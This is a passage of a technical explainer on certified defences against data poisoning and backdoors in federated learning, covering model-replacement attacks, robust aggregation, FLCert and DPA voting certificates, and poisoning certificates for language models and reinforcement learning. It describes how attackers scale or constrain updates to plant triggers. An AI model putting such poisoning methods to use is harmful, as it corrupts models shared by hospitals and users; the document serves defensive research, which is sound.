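# Certified robustness against data poisoning and backdoor attacks in collaborative learning

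## What a certificate promises when participants cannot be trusted

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model by exchanging model parameters while each keeps its own data. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives two typical cases. In one, hospitals each have too few lung-cancer scans to train a good detector and must keep them private. In the other, Google's phone keyboard needs the text people really type but should not collect it. Because nobody can inspect what a participant trains on, one who wants to corrupt the shared model meets few obstacles. A certified defence proves that, for a given input, no corruption within a stated limit changes the prediction. How useful this proof is depends on exactly what it limits and on what the method sacrifices to obtain it, since several known methods train each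 model on only part of the data.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning is the best-known branch of collaborative learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for mobile phones, with a central server that coordinates the participants, or clients. Call the number of clients n. In each round of their method, federated averaging, the server sends the current parameters w to the clients (often only to a sample of them). Client i trains a copy on its own data and returns the update uᵢ, the difference between its trained copy and w. The server then adds the average of the updates:

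w_new = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Many versions weight each client by the number of records it holds. The rounds repeat until the model stops improving.

One client may photograph mostly cats and another mostly cars, and one may hold a hundred times as many pictures as another. Data whose distribution varies between clients are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and McMahan and colleagues treat this variation as a defining feature of the setting. Honest clients therefore send different updates even when nobody is attacking.

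As a running example, suppose 20 clients train a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including cars and birds. One client is malicious, meaning an attacker controls its data and updates. The attacker wants the classifier to output "bird" for every photograph that has a small white square in the lower right corner.

### What one client can do

The simplest attack is data poisoning. The malicious client paints the white square onto some of its car photographs, relabels them as birds, and otherwise follows the protocol. The square is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. *CRFL* (2021) represents the change to each record as a shift from (x, y) to (x + δₓ, y + δᵧ), where x is the image and y the label. In model poisoning, the client changes the update itself and can send any numbers it likes. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert*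 that this includes data poisoning as a special case, because the client could directly send any update that the tampered data would produce. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates therefore withstands both.

Some attackers only want the model to fail, which a server can detect with a few test images. A backdoor is harder to detect because accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changes. The attacker trains the model to classify clean images correctly but assign the target label to images containing a trigger. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label.

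Averaging looks like some protection, since the malicious update counts for only one part in 20. But the attacker can multiply it by 20. Suppose training has nearly converged, so that the honest updates are close to zero, and suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model b. The malicious client sends 20(b − w), and the server computes

w_new ≈ w + 20(b − w) / 20 = b.

The shared model is now the attacker's model. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives this derivation for model replacement, an attack that goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). In the 2018 paper, the backdoor works immediately after a single poisoned round. An attacker who does not know n can increase the scaling factor each round and check how well the backdoor works, and even a factor too small for full replacement is effective. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) attributes the vulnerability mainly to plain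 averaging, which ignores the size of updates and does not check for outliers.

The server can clip updates, shrinking any that are longer than some length M down to M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes this defence and a way around it. An attacker who plans to scale the update by a factor β trains the backdoor while keeping the update shorter than M/β, so the scaled update stays within M.

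The threat from a single malicious client should not be overrated. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) regards full replacement as less realistic in deployed systems, and notes that a single client's backdoor may fade as training continues. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, compared attacks in 875 paired training runs and found that extra attackers with the same trigger raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. But a single attacker can make up for much of this difference by injecting repeatedly. In one setting, an attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. The number of malicious clients is therefore only a rough guide to the strength of a particular attack. It is a better basis for a proof, because a proof can allow each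 malicious client to do anything in every round.

### Robust averages and their limits

The oldest line of defence replaces the average of participants' updates with a different way of combining them. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant. The term comes from distributed computing and means a participant that may fail in an arbitrary way. In a weighted sum, a participant with non-zero weight who knows the other terms can cancel them and put anything in their place.

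Byzantine-robust aggregation limits the influence of statistical outliers. If five clients, one of them malicious, propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100 to one parameter, the mean is 20.86, but the median is 1.1 and the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging, is about 1.13. For models with many parameters, the server applies the median or trimmed mean to each coordinate separately. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. With k malicious clients among n, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − k − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, it selects the update of 1.0. Krum requires 2k + 2 < n.

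All three rules exclude the value 100. Under assumptions about the honest updates, they guarantee that training still converges, or that the poisoned parameters stay close to the clean ones. Neither guarantee determines which label the trained model gives the photograph with the white square.

Convergence concerns the error on honest data. *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (Qiao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor as a side task that the model learns alongside its main one. Honest clients have no pictures with the square, so a model can fit their data well with or without the backdoor, and a convergence theorem about the main task does not rule the backdoor out.

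A bound on the parameters also fails, because a small shift in the right ones may be enough to raise another class's score above that of the predicted class. An attacker can concentrate all the change the bound allows in weights that have little effect on clean photographs. The Neurotoxin attack does roughly this by placing the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely update, where later training is less likely to erase it.

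Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this difficulty in *Hammer and Anvil*. They measure an attack by the distance between the expected malicious update and the expected honest one. Filters and robust averages work best when that distance is large. But any rule must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it will also accept malicious updates that are close enough to the honest ones. They built attacks to exploit this and broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. They deliberately assumed an extreme attacker who knows every honest update before sending a malicious one. They also propose a defence that combines a filter with subsequent fine-tuning on a small clean dataset. Its best versions withstood every attack they tried, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

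### How the heuristics stand

Defences without a proof are hard to compare, because each paper tends to choose its own attacks. *BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, identifies these differences in set-up as the obstacle to fair comparison. In *SoK* (2025), the broadest common test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings.

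The table gives some of their results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each figure is a mean over the attacks that tamper with training data, including some that also scale or constrain the update. The two right-hand columns average the published values for the two training algorithms.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, all settings (%) | Attack success, IID data (%) | Attack success, non-IID data (%) |
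|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 89.6 | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.0 | 78.7 | 59.6 |
| Median | 90.1 | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| Krum | 88.4 | 15.9 | 42.4 |
| FLAME | 95.3 | 9.1 | 35.3 |
| FLTrust | 94.2 | 20.6 | 17.1 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the first four rows, but attack success differs by a factor of two or more, so accuracy alone does not reveal a backdoor. The trimmed mean barely helps. Krum and FLAME (which clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise) do well on IID data but lose much of their advantage when clients' data differ, presumably because honest clients then send unusual updates too. FLTrust remains effective, but the server needs a clean dataset to judge the clients' updates.

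Zhang and colleagues also combine the two goals into one score, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it, plus one minus the attack success rate. A perfect defence scores 2. Only FLAME and a variant of Krum that averages several updates reach about 1.75, and on non-IID data the best defences score about 1.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data. These scores may still overstate how well the defences work, because most attacks in the benchmark are not designed against the specific defence being tested. A new attack could also do better than those in the benchmark.

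### The certificate and certified accuracy

A certificate removes the dependence on known attacks. Let C be the set of clients when all of them are honest, and let F(C, x) be the label that the system predicts for input x after it has trained with C. Let C′ be the same set after some clients have turned malicious. Following Cao and colleagues, define the certified level K(x) as the largest number k such that

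F(C′, x) = F(C, x) for every C′ that differs from C in at most k clients.

The guarantee covers every attack by the malicious clients, who may collude, know the defence, replace all their data and send any update in any round. The comparison only makes sense if training is repeatable, so Cao and colleagues fix the random seeds, while other certificates allow a small probability of error. The proof gives a lower bound on K(x), so the true tolerance of a particular training algorithm can be higher.

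The definition also applies when a server is already under attack and has only C′, not C. The relation "differs in at most k clients" is symmetric, so if the proof certifies a level of at least k for the current system, and at most k of the current clients are malicious, the prediction agrees with the one that honest clients would have produced.

A prediction can be stable under attack and still be wrong, so certified accuracy requires both stability and correctness. CA(k) is the share of test inputs for which F(C, x) is the true label and K(x) ≥ k. Suppose the classifier labels nine of ten test photographs correctly, with certified levels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and gets the tenth wrong with level 3. Then CA(0) is 90%, CA(1) is 70%, CA(2) is 40% and CA(3) is 20%. The tenth photograph never counts because its predicted label is wrong. No attack by k malicious clients can push accuracy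 on this test set below CA(k). An experiment with a known attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could push accuracy lower.

### Poisoned records or malicious clients

Much of the work on certificates comes from centralised training, where an attacker is naturally limited by the number of records poisoned. In the experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, each of 20 clients holds about 2,400 records. A certificate that tolerates 100 altered records no longer holds if one client alters 101 of its own. To cover everything that client could alter, the certificate would have to tolerate about 2,400 changes, or 5% of all the data, and to cover two clients, about 4,800. With unbalanced data, even this calculation is unreliable, because the server does not know how many records each client holds and a malicious client can invent more. Limiting the number of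 altered records also does not limit a scaled update, which need not be the result of honest training on any dataset.

Some certificates instead cover only changes of limited size to each record, such as a few altered pixels. Qiao and colleagues object that this does not fit collaborative learning, where a user controls a large portion of the data and can change it at will. Cao and colleagues raise the same point against *CRFL*, whose proof covers only malicious clients that make a bounded change to their data and then scale their updates together in a single round.

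A certificate against k malicious clients also covers any k poisoned records, because those records belong to at most k clients. Counting clients can overstate a small attack, however, since 100 poisoned records spread over 100 clients require a certificate against 100 malicious clients. Cao and colleagues also mention that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones. Where fake clients are that easy to register, a limit on k is a poor measure of any limit on the attacker.

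### Two meanings of backdoor robustness

The certificate defined above concerns one fixed input. For backdoors, Cao and colleagues apply it to test images that already carry the trigger. If x̃ is the car with the white square, the claim is that F(C′, x̃) = F(C, x̃), meaning that the malicious clients do not change this image's label. We call this fixed-input robustness.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a stronger condition, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the training data and the test input both change. The paper counts altered training records, but written for clients, the condition is F(C′, x′) = F(C, x) for every C′ within k clients of C and every x′ within a distance ρ of x. The paper also notes that several earlier works define backdoor robustness in ways that do not cover such joint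 changes.

A small example shows the difference between fixed-input and joint robustness. Suppose a classifier answers "car" when a score is positive and "bird" when it is negative. The honestly trained model gives the clean car x a score of 2. The white square hides a wheel and lowers the score by 3, so the car with the square, x̃, scores −1. Suppose also that k malicious clients can move any score by at most 0.5. The clean car then scores between 1.5 and 2.5, and the car with the square scores between −1.5 and −0.5. Fixed-input robustness holds for both pictures because poisoning cannot change either answer. Joint robustness fails if the square lies within ρ, because adding it changes the answer from "car" to "bird" even without poisoning.

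Certified accuracy on triggered images counts this case as a failure because "bird" is the wrong label for x̃. But that figure holds only for the trigger the tester used, and a certificate for the clean image does not cover the triggered one. With fixed-input robustness, the server can certify each image as it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger or what the trigger looks like.

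Joint robustness protects the clean prediction against all sufficiently small triggers at once. The size limit is hard for visible patches to meet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a 3×3-pixel square from black to white is a change of Euclidean length 3. One set of MNIST experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses ρ = 0.2, which is less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white.

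## Majority votes over separate groups of clients

A server can certify a prediction by splitting the clients into separate groups, training one model per group, and taking a majority vote of the models. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so the other models can outvote it if the vote is not too close.

### Splitting records by hash

The method comes from centralised training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into N disjoint parts, trains one classifier on each, and outputs the label that most classifiers predict. Adding or removing one record changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Older ensemble methods such as bagging also train many models on subsets of the data, but they draw each subset independently, so a single poisoned record can appear in several.

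A hash function turns each record into a whole number h, and the remainder of h divided by N determines which part the record goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Other functions would also work, as long as the result depends only on the record. If a record's position in the file determined its part, an attacker could insert one record at the top, push every later record into a different part and so change all N models.

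Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of records added plus the number removed. An altered record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The table gives their results on MNIST, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column shows the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

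| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
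| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |

On MNIST, the majority vote is right 93% of the time even though the individual models are wrong half the time, presumably because their errors are spread over many digits. Using more parts also raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified, which is N/2. On the two harder datasets, a larger N certifies fewer changes because the models get too little data and their votes scatter.

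Levine and Feizi also show how much of this loss comes from the shortage of images. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 then reaches 89.0% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images are guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. Collaborative learning cannot use this version as it stands, because a malicious client controls its images as well as its labels.

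### Hashing clients instead of records

If records were split individually into 50 parts, a malicious client with 2,400 records would have some in practically every part and could corrupt all 50 models alone. Cao and colleagues therefore hash the client's user ID, so everything a client contributes, whether data or updates, stays in one group. They call this version FLCert-D, for "deterministic", to distinguish it from FLCert-P, which draws the groups at random.

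The server first hashes each client's ID to a number from 1 to N, which is the client's group. Each group then trains its own model with an ordinary base algorithm such as federated averaging, exchanging updates only among its members. Fixed random seeds make the training repeatable. To classify an input, the server runs all N group models on it and outputs the most frequent label. If two labels tie, the server picks the one with the smaller class index, because a random choice would invalidate a deterministic guarantee.

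Groups may use different seeds or different base algorithms. Levine and Feizi found that using a separate seed for each part makes the vote more accurate, because the models' errors are then less alike. Cao and colleagues used the same seed for every group in their experiments.

### Why the vote holds

Let v(j) be the number of group models that predict label j for an input x when all clients are honest, and let y be the winning label. Suppose k clients turn malicious.

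Each client belongs to one group, so k malicious clients can affect at most k groups. All other groups contain the same clients as they would without the attack. Because training is repeatable, these groups produce the same models and the same votes.

The proof assumes nothing about the models in the corrupted groups. In the worst case, each of them used to vote for y and now votes for the same rival label j. The new counts v′ therefore satisfy

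v′(y) ≥ v(y) − k and v′(j) ≤ v(j) + k.

Let tⱼ be 1 if j has a smaller class index than y, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The label y still beats j if v′(y) ≥ v′(j) + tⱼ. With the two bounds above, this is certain whenever

2k ≤ v(y) − v(j) − tⱼ.

The condition must hold for every rival, and it is hardest to meet for the runner-up z. The certified level is therefore

K(x) = ⌊(v(y) − v(z) − t_z) / 2⌋,

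where the brackets mean rounding down. The division by two reflects the fact that a group that switches sides takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up.

Suppose the running example has grown to 210 clients in 21 groups. For one photograph of a car, 16 models predict "car", 4 predict "bird" and 1 predicts "truck", so the vote margin is 12. If "car" has the smaller class index, the certified level is 12/2 = 6. If six groups switch from "car" to "bird", the two classes tie at 10 votes each and "car" wins. If "bird" has the smaller index, the certified level is (12 − 1)/2 rounded down, which is 5. Five switches leave "car" ahead by 11 to 9, but a sixth produces a tie, which "bird" wins.

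An attacker reaches this worst case only when every malicious client is in a different group and each of those groups previously voted for "car". Two malicious clients in the same group can change only one vote, and one in a group that already votes for "bird" does not help the attacker. But the certificate has to hold for every possible choice of k clients, so it covers only a small share of the participants. Six clients are less than 3% of 210, and even a unanimous vote of 21 groups certifies no more than 10.

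The argument does not depend on any property of the picture, the trigger or the base algorithm, so it also applies to the car with the white square, where it gives the fixed-input robustness defined earlier.

### What the proof requires of the system

Making training repeatable requires extra steps. Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part before training and use the part's number as the random seed. In federated learning, however, much of the computation happens on the clients' own devices, and phones drop out when they lose their connection. The same group could therefore produce different models on different runs, even if all its members are honest, and there would be no single F(C, x) to certify.

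A weaker guarantee still holds if the dropouts and random draws in each group are independent of what malicious clients do in other groups. The proof then applies separately to each possible outcome of these chance events, so the malicious clients could not have changed the label if the dropouts and random draws had been the same.

Any connection between the groups does more damage. Levine and Feizi found one in the training code they had adopted, which scaled the pixels in each part by constants computed from the whole training set. One altered image would therefore have slightly changed the input to every model, and the proof does not limit the effect of such a change. They corrected this by computing the constants separately for each part. Starting all groups from a model trained by all the clients together would create the same problem on a larger scale.

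User IDs must also stay fixed. Cao and colleagues chose them because clients cannot change them after registration. If a client could take a new ID when it turned malicious, it would move from one group to another, and both groups' models could change. The k malicious clients would then reach up to 2k groups, which would reduce the certified level in the example from 6 to 3. An altered record counts as two changes in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for the same reason. If a client could change its ID between training rounds, it could join every group in turn, and no certificate would remain.

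One attacker may also register many clients. With 500 groups, the vote can certify robustness to at most 250 malicious clients, so 251 accounts, each in a different group, are enough to control the outcome. If the hash assigns accounts to groups at random, some will share a group and the attacker will need about 350. That is a small number where fake clients are easy to register, so the certificate suits a consortium of known hospitals better than an app that anyone can install, unless the operator checks who is behind each account.

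### The experiments and their cost

Cao and colleagues published their experiments in 2022, in an extension of a 2021 conference paper. In the main experiment, they distributed the MNIST training images over 1,000 clients and trained 500 group models with federated averaging. Certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 81% with the images distributed evenly and 74% on a non-IID version of the dataset. A single model trained by all 1,000 clients was more accurate without an attack, but its certified accuracy was zero with even one malicious client.

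These figures are high considering how little data each model is trained on. The average group has two clients and 120 images. If the hash spreads 1,000 IDs at random over 500 groups, about 68 groups receive no client and 135 receive only one. An empty group does not affect the proof, because its untrained model still casts a fixed vote. However, that vote is little better than a guess.

The other datasets were harder. Cao and colleagues trained a ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They also trained models to recognise six activities from the phone sensors of 30 people (the human activity dataset, HAR) and to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Each person in the last two datasets is a client, so the differences between clients are real. The table shows each set-up and the largest number of malicious clients that a unanimous vote could certify against.

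| Dataset | Clients | Groups | Average clients per group | Most malicious clients certifiable | Share of all clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| HAR | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 250 | 0.3 |

Certificates against the same number of malicious clients can cover very different shares of the participants. One hundred clients are a tenth of all participants on MNIST but about one in 800 on Reddit. Adding clients without adding groups improves the group models but does not raise the maximum number of malicious clients that the vote can tolerate.

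Certified accuracy on images with a backdoor trigger was about the same as on clean images. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that the trigger is small and rarely changes the prediction of a model trained only by honest clients. They also repeated the MNIST experiment 50 times with different seeds for the hash and training, and the results varied little.

Tests of other base algorithms used fewer groups, 200, because Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are not defined for groups of two clients. The median and the trimmed mean gave about the same certified accuracy as federated averaging. Krum gave lower certified accuracy because it uses only one client's update per round, which trains weaker models. FLTrust, with 100 clean images on the server, did best when there were few malicious clients.

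Cao and colleagues also ran known attacks on these systems. With few or no malicious clients, a single shared model generally did as well as the vote or better. The vote became the better choice as the number of malicious clients grew, except with FLTrust, which resisted the attacks with or without the vote. An operator who expects only one or two weak attackers therefore gives up some accuracy to get the proof.

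Training the group models need not take more work from each client than training a single model. A client's work depends on how many rounds it takes part in. The single MNIST model needed about 1,000 rounds, with a tenth of the clients in each, so the average client took part in 100. A group model fits less data and converges in fewer than 100 rounds, so each client takes part in fewer than 100 even if it joins every round. With 100 rounds of training, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients on non-IID MNIST was 73%, one point below the level reached with longer training.

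Most of the overhead comes at prediction time, when the system has to store N models and run all of them on every input. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable because the models can be compressed and run in parallel. That is plausible for a small digit classifier on a server, but much less so for a phone that would have to store 500 language models.

Later research still uses the method. *CARVY-FL* (2026) changes how the server forms the groups but keeps them disjoint and relies on certified accuracy. An attack in 2025 posed the most serious challenge to FLCert's reputation.

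### Did an attack break the certificate?

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on federated ranking learning, an alternative to averaging updates. In this method, all clients use the same network with fixed random weights. Each client ranks the network's connections by importance, and the server adds up the ranks and keeps the connections with the highest totals. The attack targets connections near the cut-off, where a few false rankings can change which ones the server keeps.

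They measure damage by attack impact, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack. On CIFAR-10, their attack on FLCert had an impact of 83.3% with 10% malicious clients and 86.5% with 20%. Since accuracy without an attack can't exceed 100%, accuracy under attack was at most 16.7% and 13.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Gong and colleagues do not report the number of groups, the variant of FLCert, or any certified levels. Their results would contradict the proof only if an image's label changed even though its certified level was at least the number of malicious clients, and they report no such image.

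Their usual set-up makes it very likely that the attack exceeded the certified level. With 1,000 clients, 10% would be 100 malicious clients. Certifying any prediction against that many takes at least 200 groups, and certifying against 20% takes at least 400. With the 20 groups that Cao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the certificate could cover no more than 10 malicious clients, and nearly every group of 50 clients would contain at least one. Using 500 groups would meet both minimums, but each model would learn from only about 100 images. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, CIFAR-10 models trained on 50 to 200 images were right only 23 to 35% of the time. The votes of such models are widely spread, so few images would have the 200-vote margin needed to certify against 100 malicious clients.

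A comparison within the study also suggests that attackers reached most of the groups. The same attack on CIFAR-10 had less impact without FLCert than with it, at 64.5% with 10% malicious clients and about 72% with 20%. Voting among groups cannot help once most groups are corrupt, which can happen even when a small share of clients is malicious. A random group of seven clients is more likely than not to contain a malicious one if 10% of all clients are malicious, as is a group of four if 20% are.

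Gong and colleagues write that the attack gradually manipulates the global model, which then influences each local model, but it is unclear which global model they mean. If they mean the shared model within each group, their explanation is consistent with FLCert. If the models of different groups influenced one another, the implementation lacked the separation that the proof requires, and the theorem would not apply to it. In either case, the experiment shows that accuracy can collapse outside the certified range, which does not contradict the proof.

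### Votes over text and actions

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Voting on each token separately is therefore not enough to prove robustness. If an attacker changes the third token, the models vote on the fourth based on different preceding text, and the certificate for the original fourth token no longer applies.

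Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, account for each token's dependence on earlier ones by certifying text one token at a time. They split the training records into disjoint parts, fine-tune one language model on each, and have the models vote on each token before generating the next. If the first token withstands k changes to the training data, the models still vote on the second token from the same prefix. If the second token also withstands k changes, the same argument applies to the third. A passage is therefore certified against as many changes as its least robust token.

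This property, called stability, means that no token in the passage can change. Even replacing a word with a harmless synonym violates stability, so a second property, validity, requires only that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity can be much easier to certify. Suppose 21 models split their votes for the next token 8, 7 and 6, and none votes for a harmful fourth token. One corrupted model can put the second token in the lead by switching its vote from the first. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to corrupt six models, taking three votes from the first token, two from the second and one from the third, which leaves those tokens with 5 votes each and the harmful token with 6.

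In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part to call software tools. Making the system call a different tool would take a median of 249 changes to the training data, about 0.5% of the examples and almost the maximum of 250. The majority vote was correct in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each copy was trained on only 100 examples, which may have been enough because the model was already pretrained. When the 500 models ran one after another on a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

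Open-ended text was harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and used it to fine-tune three models with one to four billion parameters. Ordinary voting certified a stable beginning of about six tokens on average against one changed record, and half a token or less against nine. Validity held for longer. Even with nine changed records, the attacker could not force the next token of a given harmful reply until after at least eight tokens on average.

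These guarantees allow the attacker to choose the nine changes separately for each prompt. In practice, the attacker has to use the same poisoned dataset for all prompts. When Ghitu and Wicker accounted for this in batches of 100 prompts, the average for validity rose to at least 21 tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a known attack that poisons 10% of the preference data, far more than any of their certificates covers. At worst, the attack succeeded on 48.9% of prompts against a single model, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. Voting can thus help outside its certified range, but the attack on FLCert shows that this protection is not reliable. Their certificates are all stated in terms of the number of changed records. To certify against a number of malicious clients instead, the trainer would have to assign each client to a single part, as FLCert-D does.

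Reinforcement learning replaces labels with actions. To earn rewards, an agent follows a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state of its environment. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) hashes the agents' IDs into disjoint groups and trains one policy per group. When the actions come from a fixed list, such as pushing a cart left or right, the policies vote, and the certificate works as it does for labels.

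Many actions are continuous quantities, such as the force to apply to a pendulum. For these, Fang and colleagues use the geometric median of the proposed actions, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. Suppose five policies propose forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the system applies 1.1. An attacker who controls the first two can replace their proposals with 100, but the median rises only to 1.3. An attacker who controls three can choose any force. The guarantee is weaker than for a vote because the action can still change, but it can move only a limited distance as long as malicious agents number fewer than half the groups.

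Fang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with discrete actions (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and one with continuous actions (balancing a pendulum). They used four known attacks and one they designed, which changes the direction of the combined update as much as possible. The new attack damaged single policies even when the server used an aggregation rule designed for reinforcement learning. With group policies and a robust rule inside each group, the rewards under attack stayed close to those of plain averaging without an attack.

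The theorem covers one action in one state, but the reward depends on a whole sequence of actions. For discrete actions, the guarantee can extend to the sequence by the same reasoning as for text. If every action is certified and the environment behaves identically, the agent passes through the same states and earns the same reward. For continuous actions, even a small permitted shift in an action leads to a slightly different next state. Because the theorem compares actions only in the same state, it does not limit how far the agent may drift over many steps or how much reward it may lose.

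## Votes over randomly drawn groups

With disjoint groups, training more models leaves fewer clients to train each one, so each model is less well trained. Splitting 100 clients into groups of 10 gives 10 models and so only 10 votes. If clients may belong to several groups, the server can draw many more groups of 10, but each malicious client can then influence several models.

### From bagging to groups of clients

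Bagging, which trains each model on an independent random sample of the records, dates from 1996 and was meant to improve accuracy. It draws with replacement, so the same record can appear twice in a sample. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging also certifies predictions, because most samples miss a small set of poisoned records.

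On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on 100 images each. If 100 of the 60,000 training images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about an 85% chance of containing none of them. Certified accuracy against 100 poisoned images was 91.1%. Larger samples made the vote more accurate without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of poisoned images grew. On CIFAR-10, they raised certified accuracy considerably by building the models on features from a network pretrained on other photographs. The certificate then holds only if nobody poisoned that network.

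This proof limits the number of poisoned records, not the number of malicious clients. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore draws clients instead of records. Each group has r different clients chosen uniformly at random and trains its own model with the base algorithm. The method, called ensemble federated learning, later became FLCert-P, the probabilistic counterpart of FLCert-D.

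### Deriving the certificate

There are C(n, r) ways to choose r clients out of n. Suppose for now that the server trains a model for every possible group. Let p(j) be the share of these models that predict label j for an input x, let y be the label with the largest share, and let z be the runner-up.

If k clients turn malicious, C(n − k, r) groups contain none of them. The share of groups without a malicious client is

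q = C(n − k, r) / C(n, r).

With repeatable training, their votes stay the same. In the worst case, all other groups switch from y to z. The new shares p′ therefore satisfy

p′(y) ≥ p(y) − (1 − q) and p′(z) ≤ p(z) + (1 − q).

The label y is certain to win if

p(y) − p(z) > 2 − 2q.

The certified level is the largest k that meets this condition. The table gives the values for 100 clients in groups of 10.

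| Malicious clients | Groups without a malicious client (%) | Gap that the top two labels must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 72.7 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 65.2 | 0.697 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 0.832 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 0.955 |
| 7 | 46.7 | 1.067 |

A unanimous vote has the largest possible gap, 1, and tolerates six malicious clients. Tolerating seven would require a gap above 1. The first malicious client is in 10% of the groups, but the sixth adds only about 6%, because many of its groups already contain one of the other five.

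The condition for bagging has the same form. If an attacker alters e of D records and each sample contains s records, then q = (1 − e/D)^s. If the attacker can only delete records, the gap has to exceed only 1 − q, because deletion can take votes away from the leading label but cannot put data of the attacker's choosing into any sample.

### Why the bound is tight

The certified number of malicious clients is the largest that can be proved from the label probabilities alone. For any larger number, Cao and colleagues construct a base algorithm that is consistent with those probabilities but lets the attacker change the winning label or force a tie.

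The algorithm is a table that assigns a label to every group of clients. Suppose the vote for "car" is unanimous when all clients are honest, and seven clients then become malicious. The table assigns "car" to every group of honest clients and "bird" to every group that contains at least one malicious client. Groups with a malicious client make up 53.3% of the total, so "bird" wins the vote.

In practice, a single malicious client in a group of ten may fail to change the model's answer, especially if the group uses a robust aggregation rule. The true tolerance can therefore be well above the certified level, but proving this would require some fact about how the models learn. Cao and colleagues leave that to future work. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random sampling with added noise and reproduces the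 bagging certificate for altered records, but the gap remains. Rose and Oprea list as a limitation that their method uses no properties of the dataset or the learner.

### Estimating the vote from a sample of groups

One hundred clients can form about 17.3 trillion different groups of 10. The server can train models on only a small random sample of N groups, so it must estimate the label probabilities from those models' votes.

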